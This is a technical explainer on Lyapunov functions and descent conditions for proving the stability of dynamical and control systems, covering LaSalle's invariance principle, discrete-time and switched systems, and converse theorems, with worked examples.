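# Lyapunov functions and descent conditions for controllers and AI systems

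## What is a Lyapunov function, and what does it prove?

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a changing system a number that never rises as the system runs. The number is zero at a resting point and positive at all other nearby states. Anyone who finds such a function can prove that the system stays close to the resting point, and often that it returns there after a disturbance, without solving the equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918) introduced the idea in his 1892 doctoral thesis. It is now a standard tool of control engineering, and Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, also mentions uses in biology and economics.

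### States, trajectories and equilibria

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines the system's future behavior. Peet (2021), in *LMI Methods in Optimal and Robust Control*, defines it as the knowledge needed to carry the solution forward in time. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum passing through the vertical may be swinging in either direction.

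The state x of a system moves according to the rule x' = f(x), where x' is the state's rate of change and f gives a velocity for every state. A trajectory x(t) is the path the state follows from a given start. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system placed there stays there. A shift of coordinates puts the equilibrium at the origin, x = 0.

Many systems also accept an input u, such as the torque of a motor, and obey x' = f(x, u). A controller is a rule u = k(x) that sets the input based on the state. Substituting this rule gives the closed loop x' = f(x, k(x)), which has no free input. The basic method applies to systems without a free input, whether they run by themselves or with a controller.

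### The energy of a damped pendulum

Take a mass m on a rigid rod of length l, with friction b > 0 at the pivot and θ for the angle from the hanging position. Newton's law gives

ml²θ'' + mgl sin θ = −bθ'.

In practice there is no closed formula for θ(t), as Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, points out, so the long-run behaviour has to come from somewhere else. Tedrake takes it from the total energy, kinetic plus potential. With the potential energy measured from the lowest point,

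E = ½ml²θ'² + mgl(1 − cos θ).

Differentiating with respect to time gives

E' = θ'(ml²θ'' + mgl sin θ) = −bθ'² ≤ 0.

The bracket is the left-hand side of the equation of motion, so we can replace it with −bθ'. Energy therefore never increases, for any starting state and any amount of friction.

For example, suppose m is 1 kg, l is 1 m and g is 9.8 m/s², and we release the pendulum at rest from 60 degrees. Its energy starts at 9.8 × (1 − ½) = 4.9 joules and never rises above that. The pendulum therefore can't swing past 60 degrees or turn faster than √9.8 ≈ 3.1 radians per second, because either would take more energy.

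At the end of each swing, θ' is zero for an instant, so E' is zero too, even though the pendulum is not at an equilibrium. Proving that the pendulum comes to rest therefore also requires LaSalle's invariance principle, which concerns where a system can remain while its energy stays constant.

### What "stable" means

Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, complain that confusion about the fundamental concepts has settled in over the years, so the definitions need care. Let ‖x‖ be the distance of the state from the origin.

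- The equilibrium is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε at all later times. Whatever tolerance someone sets, a close enough start keeps the system within it.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough also converges to it.
- It is exponentially stable if there are positive constants K and γ such that ‖x(t)‖ ≤ K e^(−γt) ‖x(0)‖ for all starts close enough.

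A frictionless pendulum is stable at the bottom but not asymptotically stable, since a small swing stays small but never dies out. The system x' = −x³ is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable, because its solution x(0)/√(1 + 2x(0)²t) shrinks only like 1/√t.

Convergence alone does not imply stability, and Caltech's *Nonlinear Systems* (2011) leaves the student to explain why. An angle φ on a circle with φ' = 1 − cos φ is one example. Its only equilibrium is φ = 0, and every trajectory converges to it. But a trajectory that starts slightly past zero first travels all the way round the circle, so no bound δ on the starting distance, however small, keeps every trajectory near the equilibrium.

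Whether a motion is stable also depends on which quantities one watches. *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* (Liapounoff, 1907), the French edition of Lyapunov's thesis, gives the example of a body on a circular orbit under gravity. The body's distance from the centre and its speed are stable, but its position in rectangular coordinates is unstable, because a slightly disturbed orbit has a slightly different period and the body drifts ever further ahead of or behind its undisturbed position.

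### Lyapunov's direct method

The energy argument works for any function with the right two properties, whether or not it has a physical meaning. Let D be an open region around the origin and V a function on D with continuous derivatives, such that V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other point of D. Write V' for the rate at which V changes along the motion. Then:

- if V' ≤ 0 throughout D, the origin is stable;
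- if V' < 0 everywhere in D except at the origin, it is asymptotically stable.

To check these inequalities one needs V' at each state, and the chain rule supplies it:

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x).

Here ∇V is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of V, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The formula depends on a trajectory x(t) only through its velocity, which the equation of motion gives as f(x). So V' is a function of the state, and we can compute it from V and f without knowing any trajectory. Hatvani considers this substitution the brilliant part of the method. Lecture notes from Lund University give a geometric picture in which V' < 0 means that the velocity makes an obtuse angle with the gradient and so points toward lower V.

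The proof of stability uses sublevel sets, which are the sets of states where V is at most some chosen value.

1. Pick a tolerance ε, small enough that the ball of radius ε around the origin, with its surface, lies inside D.
2. Let c be the smallest value of V on the surface of that ball. V is continuous and positive there and the surface is closed and bounded, so c exists and is greater than zero.
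3. V is continuous and V(0) = 0, so there is a smaller ball, of radius δ, in which V is everywhere below c.
4. Start the system in the smaller ball. V begins below c and never rises, so it stays below c.
5. To get out of the larger ball the trajectory would have to cross its surface, where V is at least c. It therefore never gets out.

Lyapunov's proof of 1892 has the same steps. Peet adds that, for well-behaved f, a trajectory that cannot leave a bounded set also exists for all time. Without that bound, a solution may exist only for a finite time. For example, the solution of x' = x² from x(0) = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at time 1.

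To prove asymptotic stability, we must also show that V cannot level off at a positive value. If it did, the trajectory would keep a minimum distance from the origin, and in the shell between that distance and ε the rate V' would stay below some negative number −r. V would then decrease by at least r per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and the state therefore tends to the origin.

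For exponential stability Tedrake gives the condition V' ≤ −αV with α > 0. This makes V itself decay exponentially, since V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0)), but by itself it does not settle how fast the state decays. The function V = e^(−1/x²), set to zero at the origin, satisfies V' = −2V for the system x' = −x³, whose state shrinks far more slowly than any exponential. What closes the gap is a condition that Peet includes: V must lie between two multiples of the squared distance, c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖². The two inequalities together give

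‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(c₂/c₁) e^(−αt/2) ‖x(0)‖.

All these theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. If a candidate V fails the test, that proves nothing about the system, and another function may succeed. Lyapunov gave separate theorems for proving instability. In the simplest case, V' is positive at every state near the equilibrium except the equilibrium itself, and V is positive at some points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. If the system starts at such a point, V grows until the state has moved a fixed distance away from the equilibrium, no matter how close it started.

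### Regions of attraction

Most real systems recover only from disturbances of limited size. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to it, and sublevel sets give a way to find at least part of it. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system

x' = −x + x³,

which has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. With V = ½x²,

V' = x(−x + x³) = −x²(1 − x²).

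This is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. Every starting point strictly between −1 and 1 lies in a sublevel set {V ≤ c} with c < ½. V decreases everywhere in such a set except at zero, so the trajectory stays in the set and converges to zero. The open interval (−1, 1) therefore belongs to the region of attraction. No other points do, because the system stays still at ±1 and moves outwards beyond them (at x = 1.1 the velocity is +0.231), so in this case V gives the exact region.

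In more than one dimension, it matters that the certified region is a sublevel set of V and not simply the set where V' < 0. Suppose V = x₁² + 4x₂² and descent holds inside the disc of radius 1. A trajectory could start in the disc at (0, 0.9), where V = 3.24, and leave it near (1, 0), where V is close to 1, with V decreasing the whole way. Outside the disc, V is not guaranteed to keep decreasing. The largest sublevel set inside the disc is the ellipse V ≤ 1, and the argument holds only for trajectories that start in its interior. A different V, with differently shaped sublevel sets, might certify more of the true region.

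### Global claims

It is tempting to conclude that if V > 0 and V' < 0 at every state except the origin, all trajectories converge to the origin. They need not. Lecture notes from KTH (2011) give the function

V = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂²

as a warning. Its first term never reaches 1, however large x₁ becomes, so the sublevel sets with c ≥ 1 stretch to infinity and no longer hold a trajectory in. The following system shows the failure:

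x₁' = 2x₂ − 6x₁/(1 + x₁²)²

x₂' = −2(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + x₁²)²

Computing ∇V · f gives V' = −12x₁²/(1 + x₁²)⁴ − 4x₂²/(1 + x₁²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Yet from the starting point (3, 2), x₁ grows without bound, at nearly 4 units per unit of time, while x₂ settles at about 1.96. V still decreases throughout, from 4.9 towards roughly 4.85.

The usual remedy is to require that V(x) grow without bound as ‖x‖ does, a property called "radially unbounded". Every sublevel set is then bounded, every trajectory stays inside the one where it starts, and the local proof carries over to the whole space. Tedrake notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary; the proof only needs each trajectory to remain bounded. No choice of V could give a global result for the pendulum, because it has other equilibria, including the upright position, and a pendulum that starts exactly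 at one of these never moves to the bottom (University of Illinois course notes, 2026).

### Linear systems and the Lyapunov equation

For linear systems the search for V reduces to solving a set of linear equations. Let x' = Ax, where A is a square matrix of constants, and try V = xᵀPx with P a symmetric matrix. The product rule gives V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Choose any symmetric matrix Q that is positive definite, meaning that xᵀQx > 0 for every x other than zero, and solve

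AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. This is the Lyapunov equation. If the solution P is positive definite, V is positive away from the origin, V' = −xᵀQx is negative there, and the origin is globally exponentially stable. If the system is stable in this sense, moreover, the equation has a positive definite solution for every such Q, so for linear systems the method never fails. Lyapunov's thesis contains this result in a wider form, for homogeneous polynomials of any even degree.

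As a small case, take a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 2 with damping 3. With x₁ the position and x₂ the velocity, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −2x₁ − 3x₂, so A has rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3). Let Q be the identity matrix and let P have rows (p, q) and (q, r). The Lyapunov equation becomes three ordinary ones:

−4q = −1, p − 3q − 2r = 0, 2q − 6r = −1.

Their solution is q = ¼, r = ¼, p = 5/4. P is positive definite, because its top-left entry and its determinant (also ¼) are both positive. Hence

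V = 1.25x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.25x₂², V' = −x₁² − x₂².

The mechanical energy of the same system, x₁² + ½x₂², changes at the rate −3x₂², which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest. The function obtained from the Lyapunov equation decreases even at those moments because of its mixed term x₁x₂.

The function also gives a loose bound on the speed of convergence. The eigenvalues of P, about 0.19 and 1.31, serve as c₁ and c₂ in the earlier estimate, with α = 1/1.31. This gives ‖x(t)‖ ≤ 2.62 e^(−0.38t) ‖x(0)‖, but even the slowest solutions of this system decay faster, like e^(−t).

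For a nonlinear system, engineers often solve the Lyapunov equation for the linear part of f at the equilibrium, then test the resulting V on the full system. The function ½x² in the cubic example comes from this method. The linear part is x' = −x, and the Lyapunov equation with Q = 1 gives P = ½.

### What the thesis of 1892 set out to do

Replacing a system with its linear part was common practice long before Lyapunov, and his doubts about it prompted his thesis. In the preface he objected that nothing justifies this step in advance, since it replaces the problem with another that may be unrelated. His stated aim was to find the cases in which this "first approximation" settles the question of stability, and to give methods for at least some of the cases in which it does not.

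Linearization cannot distinguish the systems x' = −x³ and x' = x³, because both have the linear part x' = 0. With V = ½x², the direct method shows that the origin is asymptotically stable for the first system, where V' = −x⁴, and unstable for the second, where V' = x⁴.

Lyapunov divided the procedures for studying stability into two methods. The first uses solutions of the equations, usually written as infinite series. The second, called the direct method, doesn't need solutions. It was modeled on a theorem of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, which states that a mechanical system without friction is stable where its potential energy has a minimum. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had given a short proof of this theorem using conservation of energy. According to Hatvani, Lyapunov saw that the proof works for any system of differential equations for which someone can find a function that behaves like energy.

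Lyapunov defended the thesis in Moscow in October 1892, according to MacTutor's *Aleksandr Mikhailovich Lyapunov*, and later revised the French translation that appeared in 1907. The examples in the thesis are mostly analytic; Lyapunov planned a chapter on applications to mechanics but dropped it. By 1960, engineers were using the method. Kalman and Bertram (1960) called it the most general approach then available to the stability of dynamic systems, and used it to optimise control systems and to design relay servos, mechanisms that steer by switching a motor on and off.

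## Which kinds of descent are there, and what does each guarantee?

The guarantee a Lyapunov function V provides depends on how V changes along the system's motion. If V never rises, the equilibrium is stable. Progressively stricter conditions add convergence, a rate of convergence, and arrival by a definite time. Other conditions guarantee convergence even if V rises for a while. All of these conditions assume a known system without noise. For random systems, the usual condition is that V falls in expectation.

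### Non-increasing V and LaSalle's invariance principle

The energy of the damped pendulum satisfies E' = −bθ'² ≤ 0. This inequality alone doesn't show that the pendulum comes to rest, but LaSalle's invariance principle does. *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory* traces the principle to work that Joseph LaSalle published in 1960 and, with Solomon Lefschetz, in 1961.

The principle uses invariant sets, which are sets of states that the system never leaves once inside. Let G be a bounded sublevel set of V on which V' ≤ 0. Let Z be the part of G where V' = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside Z. Then every trajectory that starts in G converges to M.

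1. The trajectory stays in G, where V has a lower bound. V never rises, so it tends to some limit c.
2. Because G is bounded, there are states to which the trajectory keeps returning, ever more closely. The trajectory approaches the set of these limit points, and V equals c at each of them.
3. A system started at a limit point only ever visits other limit points, because solutions depend continuously on where they start.
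4. V is therefore constant along any such motion, so V' = 0 there. The limit points form an invariant set inside Z, and M contains them all.

For the pendulum, Z consists of the states with θ' = 0. A pendulum that remains in Z also has θ'' = 0, so the equation of motion reduces to mgl sin θ = 0. Only the hanging and upright rest positions satisfy this. The pendulum released from 60 degrees has 4.9 joules of energy, but the upright position requires 2mgl = 19.6 joules. The hanging position is therefore the only equilibrium it can reach, and it comes to rest there.

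A larger G covers more starting states but may weaken the conclusion. The lecture slides *Stability* show this for a pendulum whose upright position has an energy of about 192. The connected part of {V ≤ 100} around the origin contains only one equilibrium, so every trajectory in it ends there. The set {V ≤ 300} contains all the hanging and upright positions, so the principle no longer determines which of them a trajectory approaches.

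*An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (LaSalle, 1968) does not require V to be positive. Even V = 0 qualifies, but then Z is the whole space and the theorem gives no information. Adding two such functions can help, because the derivative of the sum is zero only where both derivatives are zero.

M need not be a single point. Tedrake's controller swings up a pole hinged to a cart by pumping energy into the pole. Let V be half the squared difference between the pole's energy and its energy when upright. Then V' ≤ 0, and unless the pole starts out hanging exactly at rest, it tends to the set of motions with the upright energy. This brings it near the top but does not hold it there, so a second controller has to take over.

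The argument can also fail if the rule of motion changes with time, because step 3 then breaks down. LaSalle's example is a mass on a spring whose damping grows without limit:

x'' + (2 + eᵗ)x' + x = 0.

The function ½(x² + x'²) never increases, and x = 0 is the only equilibrium. Yet x = 1 + e^(−t) is a solution, which tends to 1 because the damping grows too fast for the spring to return the mass to 0. LaSalle shows that solutions do converge to 0 if the damping stays between two positive bounds, and proves a version of the principle for systems that vary periodically.

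Finding M usually takes a short argument by hand, which is awkward for a computer. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) replaces this argument with a sufficient condition on successive derivatives of V, which an automatic solver can check. Its example is

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁³ − x₂³, V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂².

Here V' = −4x₂⁴, which is zero on the whole line x₂ = 0. Along a trajectory that stayed on that line, every higher derivative of V would also be zero. But on the line the fifth derivative is −96x₁¹², which is zero only at the origin. The origin is therefore the only invariant set in Z, and every trajectory converges to it.

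### Strict, exponential and finite-time descent

If V' < 0 everywhere except at the origin, Z contains only the origin. This strict descent proves asymptotic stability without LaSalle's principle, but convergence may be arbitrarily slow.

To obtain a rate, one bounds V' by a function of V. If V' ≤ −cVᵃ for positive constants c and a, then V stays at or below the solution of V' = −cVᵃ with the same starting value. The rate depends strongly on the exponent a, as the following table shows for c = 2 and a starting value of V = 4.

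| Equation | Solution | V at time 2 | V at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V' = −2V² | 4/(1 + 8t) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| V' = −2V | 4e^(−2t) | 0.07 | 0.000000008 |
| V' = −2√V | (2 − t)² up to t = 2, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system x' = −x³ belongs with the first row, since V = ½x² gives V' = −4V².

Exponential descent, V' ≤ −cV, cuts V by a fixed factor in a fixed time, whatever the starting value. With c = 2, a thousandfold reduction takes at most about 3.5 units of time. The state itself may decay far more slowly, as the function e^(−1/x²) showed for x' = −x³. That case is not a curiosity: Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, construct a function with exponential descent for every globally asymptotically stable system. Given a V with V' ≤ −α(V), where α is a suitable positive function, they define

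W = exp(−∫ ds/α(s)), with the integral running from V to 1.

The chain rule gives W' = W·V'/α(V) ≤ −W.

Grüne and colleagues show that, in every dimension except four and five, a change of coordinates turns any globally asymptotically stable system into an exponentially stable one. They see no practical use for this, because finding the coordinates is no easier than finding a Lyapunov function. But the result means that an exponential rate depends on how one measures distance from the equilibrium.

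Under exponential descent, V may never actually reach zero. Finite-time descent,

V' ≤ −cVᵃ with 0 < a < 1,

forces it to do so. While V is positive, the chain rule gives

(V^(1−a))' = (1 − a)V^(−a)V' ≤ −c(1 − a).

So V^(1−a) falls at least as fast as a straight line with slope −c(1 − a), and the system arrives no later than

T = V(x(0))^(1−a) / (c(1 − a)).

For V = 4, c = 2 and a = ½, this gives T = 2, as in the table. The theorem and the time bound come from Bhat and Bernstein's *Finite-time stability of continuous autonomous systems*.

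Most familiar models cannot satisfy this condition. If f is Lipschitz near the origin, meaning that ‖f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ for some constant L, the distance to the origin cannot shrink faster than e^(−Lt), so it never reaches zero. Finite-time arrival requires a velocity that stays large compared with the remaining distance. For example, let x' = −√x for x > 0 and x' = √(−x) for x < 0. With V = x², V' = −2V^(3/4), and the arrival time is at most 2√|x(0)|. A trajectory starting at 1 therefore arrives by time 2, and one starting at 4 arrives by time 4.

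Kisole, Garg and Peet (2025), in *Bounding the Settling Time of Finite-Time Stable Systems using Sum of Squares*, mention two uses: sliding mode control, which drives the state onto a chosen surface and keeps it there, and scheduling a robot's movements when each must start from a particular pose. Standard software for polynomials does not apply directly, because no polynomial system is finite-time stable, so Kisole and colleagues change variables. For positive x, for instance, substituting x = z⁶ turns −x^(1/2) − x^(1/3) into the polynomial −z³ − z².

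### Descent in discrete time

A digital controller or an iterative algorithm moves in steps, x_{k+1} = f(x_k), where f now gives the next state instead of a velocity. The derivative of V gives way to a difference:

V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than 0.

With V continuous, positive away from the origin and radially unbounded, this looks sufficient for global asymptotic stability. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, state the theorem in that form and allow f to be non-smooth. If f may also jump, however, the statement is false. Let

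f(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x > 1, and f(x) = x/2 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

with the mirror image for negative x, and take V = |x|. On both pieces f(x) is smaller than x, so V falls at every step. Starting from 3, the state goes through 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and tends to 1. The number 1 is not even an equilibrium, since f(1) = ½, but the trajectory never gets there.

In this example, trajectories that start within distance 1 of the origin still converge to it. With more jumps, even these can fail to converge to the origin. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let f(x) be the midpoint of x and 1/(n+1) when 1/(n+1) < x ≤ 1/n. V = |x| again falls at every step, but a trajectory that starts in one of these intervals stays above its lower end, 1/(n+1). The origin is stable, but no trajectory that starts in (0, 1] converges to it.

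Requiring f to be continuous restores the argument used in continuous time. If V levelled off at a positive value, the state would remain in a closed, bounded set that excludes the origin. The continuous function V(x) − V(f(x)) has a smallest value r > 0 on that set, so V would fall by at least r at every step and eventually drop below the value at which it was supposed to level off, a contradiction.

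For a discontinuous f, one can instead put the margin into the condition:

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖),

where α is continuous and increasing, with α(0) = 0. The first example violates this condition. At x = 1 + d the fall is only d/2, which shrinks to nothing although x stays more than 1 away from the origin. A stronger requirement is V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x) with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, which makes V decay geometrically, the counterpart of exponential descent.

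Discontinuous maps arise in engineering practice. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, point to model predictive control, which solves a planning problem at each step, and event-based control, which updates the input only when a specified condition is met. In both, a tiny change in the state can lead to a different decision.

### Letting V rise for a few steps

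Convergence requires V to tend to zero, but not to fall at every step. Ahmadi and Parrilo exploit this freedom. A simple system may follow a path along which every simple V sometimes rises, so that a V which always falls has to be complicated. They replace the one-step condition with a weighted one over two steps:

τ(V_{k+2} − V_k) + (V_{k+1} − V_k) < 0, with τ ≥ 0,

where V_k is short for V(x_k). For τ = 1 this means that V exceeds the average of its next two values.

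In one of their examples, the factor that multiplies x depends on its size:

- by 2/5 when |x| is at least 9;
- by 3/4 when |x| is from 7 up to 9;
- by 3/2 when |x| is from 6 up to 7;
- by 1/2 when |x| is below 6.

The state goes from 21 to 8.4, 6.3, 9.45, 3.78 and then steadily down. No quadratic V falls at every step, because the state moves outwards from 6.3 to 9.45. No quadratic V falls over every pair of steps either, because 9.45 also exceeds 8.4. The two-step condition, however, holds with V = |x| for every τ between 1.25 and 2. The lower limit comes from states that grow by half and are then multiplied by 2/5, for which the condition is τ(0.6 − 1) + 0.5 < 0. The upper limit comes from states that shrink by a quarter and then grow by half, for which it is τ(1.125 − 1) − 0.25 < 0.

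Ahmadi and Parrilo also give a more flexible version with two functions, V¹ and V² (the superscripts are labels, not powers):

(V²_{k+2} − V²_k) + (V¹_{k+1} − V¹_k) < 0.

Its proof constructs an ordinary Lyapunov function. Adding V²_{k+1} to both sides and rearranging shows that

W(x) = V¹(x) + V²(x) + V²(f(x))

falls at every step. In the numerical example with τ = 1.5, W is 2.5|x| + 1.5|f(x)|, and along the trajectory from 21 it takes the values 65.1, 30.5, 29.9, 29.3 and 12.3. The map in this example jumps at 6, 7 and 9, so continuity cannot complete the proof. But W falls by at least |x|/16 at each step, which is the margin a discontinuous map requires.

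Multi-step conditions therefore apply only to systems that already have an ordinary Lyapunov function. They make the search simpler, because the ordinary function W contains f and can be far more complicated than V¹ and V². Ahmadi and Parrilo tested this on three 4 × 4 matrices by computing upper bounds on the fastest growth per step that any order of applying them can produce, which is at least 8.91. A single quadratic falling at every step gave a bound of 9.77, one falling over two steps gave 9.19, and the combined condition gave 8.98. An ordinary Lyapunov function of degree four gave a slightly tighter bound of 8.92, but its search had 35 free parameters, compared with 20 for the combined condition. The same relaxation can be used for learned policies, whose candidate functions often increase at some steps.

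In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that V be lower after some fixed time d, so that V(x(t + d)) < V(x(t)). This again gives an ordinary Lyapunov function W, the integral of V along the trajectory over the next d units of time. Its derivative is V(x(t + d)) − V(x(t)), which is negative. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) uses a condition of this kind to construct Lyapunov functions. Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the solution over the time d, which the direct method was meant to avoid.

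### Conditions on higher derivatives

Higher derivatives of V along the motion offer a way to look ahead without solving the equations. Adding only the second derivative doesn't help, as Butz (1969) showed in *Higher order derivatives of Liapunov functions*. If V > 0 and τV'' + V' < 0 away from the origin, with τ > 0, then V' must already be negative there, so V can't rise even temporarily, however negative V'' is. This is because the inequality makes e^(t/τ)V' decrease with time. If V' were zero or positive at some moment, it would have been positive before that, and larger the further back one traced the motion. Going backwards, V would fall ever faster and eventually become negative, which contradicts V > 0.

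With a third derivative the condition gains real content. Butz proved that

τ₂V''' + τ₁V'' + V' < 0 for all x other than 0, with τ₁, τ₂ ≥ 0,

is enough for asymptotic stability even where V' is sometimes positive. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in *On Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions*, found an ordinary Lyapunov function here as well:

W = τ₂V'' + τ₁V' + V.

The derivative of W is the left-hand side of Butz's inequality, so W strictly decreases. W must also be positive away from the origin. Every trajectory tends to the origin, where W = 0, and a strictly decreasing quantity that starts at or below zero cannot tend to zero.

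They therefore recommend searching for such a W directly and dropping the separate conditions on V and the constants. In a three-variable polynomial example, a search for a quadratic Lyapunov function failed. Adding the derivative of the linear function V₂ = 0.36x₂ to a quadratic V₁ gave a Lyapunov function, V₁ + V₂', of degree six. A direct search among polynomials of degree six would have involved 68 more unknowns.

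### Systems that switch between modes

Many systems follow one rule of motion for a while and then another, like a car changing gear. Stability of every mode does not imply stability of the whole. Take two modes, with matrices that Ahmadi and Parrilo use in another example:

- mode 1: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + 5x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂;
- mode 2: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂, x₂' = −5x₁ − 0.1x₂.

Each mode on its own spirals clockwise into the origin. Mode 1 moves along ellipses stretched in the x₁ direction, and mode 2 along ones stretched in the x₂ direction. Suppose mode 1 is active where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and mode 2 where the signs differ. Each quarter turn runs from the short axis of an ellipse to its long axis and multiplies the distance from the origin by about 2.08, so the system diverges. If the two modes swap regions, each quarter turn multiplies the distance by about 0.42 and the system converges.

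Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives each mode i its own function Vᵢ and requires two things:

- while mode i is active, Vᵢ does not rise;
- when the system enters mode i again, Vᵢ is no higher than when the system last left that mode.

In between, Vᵢ may rise. The origin is stable if there are finitely many modes and finitely many switches in any finite time. For two modes, the proof uses three nested balls. The outer ball is the tolerance. The middle ball is small enough that both functions are lower inside it than anywhere on the outer ball's surface, and the inner ball has the same relation to the middle one. A trajectory that starts in the inner ball stays in the middle ball until its first switch. Each function is therefore low enough at its mode's first activation to keep the trajectory inside the outer ball, and the second requirement keeps it low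 enough at every later activation. Branicky also proves a discrete-time version, which requires balls small enough that a single step from one cannot leave the next larger one.

For the modes above, V₁ = x₁² + 5x₂² and V₂ = 5x₁² + x₂² each satisfy Vᵢ' = −0.2Vᵢ while their own mode is active. If the state starts at (0, 1) in the stable arrangement, V₂ is 1 when mode 2 begins, 0.87 when it ends and 0.03 when it begins again. In the unstable arrangement, V₁ is 5 when mode 1 first begins and about 94 when it begins again.

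Branicky's theorem proves stability but not convergence. The state also converges if each mode is asymptotically stable by itself and Vᵢ falls, from one activation of mode i to the next, by a positive amount that depends on the distance from the origin. Branicky points out that Peleties and DeCarlo's 1991 paper on asymptotic stability under switching proved only convergence, and that the new theorem supplies the missing proof of stability.

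The second requirement is hard to check in general, because it concerns the states at which switches occur. A single V that falls in every mode avoids this problem and allows switching in any order, but such a common function may not exist. An intermediate approach is possible when the time between switches is limited. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds*, Della Rossa (2025) adapts multiple Lyapunov functions to systems with a minimum and maximum time between switches, and obtains necessary and sufficient conditions for uniform stability.

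### The conditions compared

In the table, V is continuous, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Global conclusions also need V to be radially unbounded.

| Condition | Conclusion | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| V' ≤ 0 | Stability; bounded trajectories approach the largest invariant set where V' = 0 | Mechanical systems with friction, with energy as V |
| V' < 0 away from the origin | Asymptotic stability, with no rate | Nonlinear systems in general |
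| V' ≤ −cV, with V between two multiples of ‖x‖² | Exponential stability | Linear systems, and nonlinear ones near an equilibrium |
| V' ≤ −cVᵃ, 0 < a < 1 | Arrival by time V(x(0))^(1−a)/(c(1 − a)) | Sliding mode control; timed robot movements |
| V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 away from the origin, f continuous | Asymptotic stability in discrete time | Digital controllers and iterative algorithms |
| V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) | The same, even if f jumps | Model predictive and event-based control |
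| Weighted fall over several steps, with f continuous or a margin as above | Asymptotic stability, though V may rise at some steps | Finding a simple V for a system with complicated paths |
| τ₂V''' + τ₁V'' + V' < 0 away from the origin | Asymptotic stability, though V' may be positive at times | Polynomial systems for which a simple V fails |
| Each Vᵢ does not rise in its own mode and is no higher on re-entry than at the last exit | Stability; convergence needs a definite fall between activations | Systems that switch between modes |

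## Does every stable system have a Lyapunov function, and how hard is it to find?

If a system's rule of motion is continuous and does not change with time, asymptotic stability guarantees that a Lyapunov function V exists. Mathematicians call such results converse theorems because they reverse Lyapunov's argument, deriving V from stability. The standard proof builds V from the system's trajectories, which are usually unknown. There is also no general method for finding V, because mathematicians proved in 2026 that no algorithm can decide stability for every polynomial system.

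### The converse theorems

Lyapunov's result that the Lyapunov equation never fails for stable linear systems was the first converse theorem. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces how others extended it to nonlinear systems, mostly by the end of the 1950s. Two results matter most here:

- José Luis Massera, in 1949, assumed that f has continuous derivatives and is either independent of time or periodic in it. If the origin is asymptotically stable, there is a V with continuous derivatives.
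- Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera, in papers submitted within eight weeks of each other in 1955, needed only a continuous f and obtained a V that is infinitely differentiable. They assumed global asymptotic stability that is uniform in the starting time, which is automatic if f does not depend on time. Massera also assumed that each state has only one future trajectory; Kurzweil did not.

Convergence is essential. Kellett notes that a system that is stable but not asymptotically stable may have no V that depends on the state alone. The system

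x' = x³ sin²(π/x), with x' = 0 at x = 0,

illustrates this. The state stands still at ±1, ±1/2, ±1/3 and so on, and everywhere else it moves away from the origin. The origin is stable, because a trajectory that starts below 1/n can never pass 1/n. Now suppose that a continuous V never rises. A trajectory that starts just above 1/3 climbs towards 1/2, so V(1/2) ≤ V(1/3). In the same way V(1/3) ≤ V(1/4), and so on. V is therefore at least V(1) > 0 at points arbitrarily close to the origin, which contradicts V(0) = 0.

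A function of state and time still works. Persidskii used the trajectory's smallest distance from the origin since a fixed starting time. This minimum can't rise, and in the example it is the distance at the start.

### Building V from the future trajectory

Massera's construction adds up how far from the origin the state will be over its whole future. In its simplest form,

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt, where x(0) = x.

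As the system runs, less of the future remains to be added up, so V falls at the rate V' = −‖x‖². For x' = −x the trajectory is xe^(−t), and

V(x) = x² ∫₀^∞ e^(−2t) dt = x²/2.

Differentiating confirms that V' = x · (−x) = −x².

For any stable linear system, this integral is a quadratic function, and solving the Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity matrix gives it without integration. The damped spring's function, 1.25x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.25x₂², is such an integral. If the mass starts at rest at x₁ = 1, the squared distance of its state from the origin integrates to 1.25 over all time.

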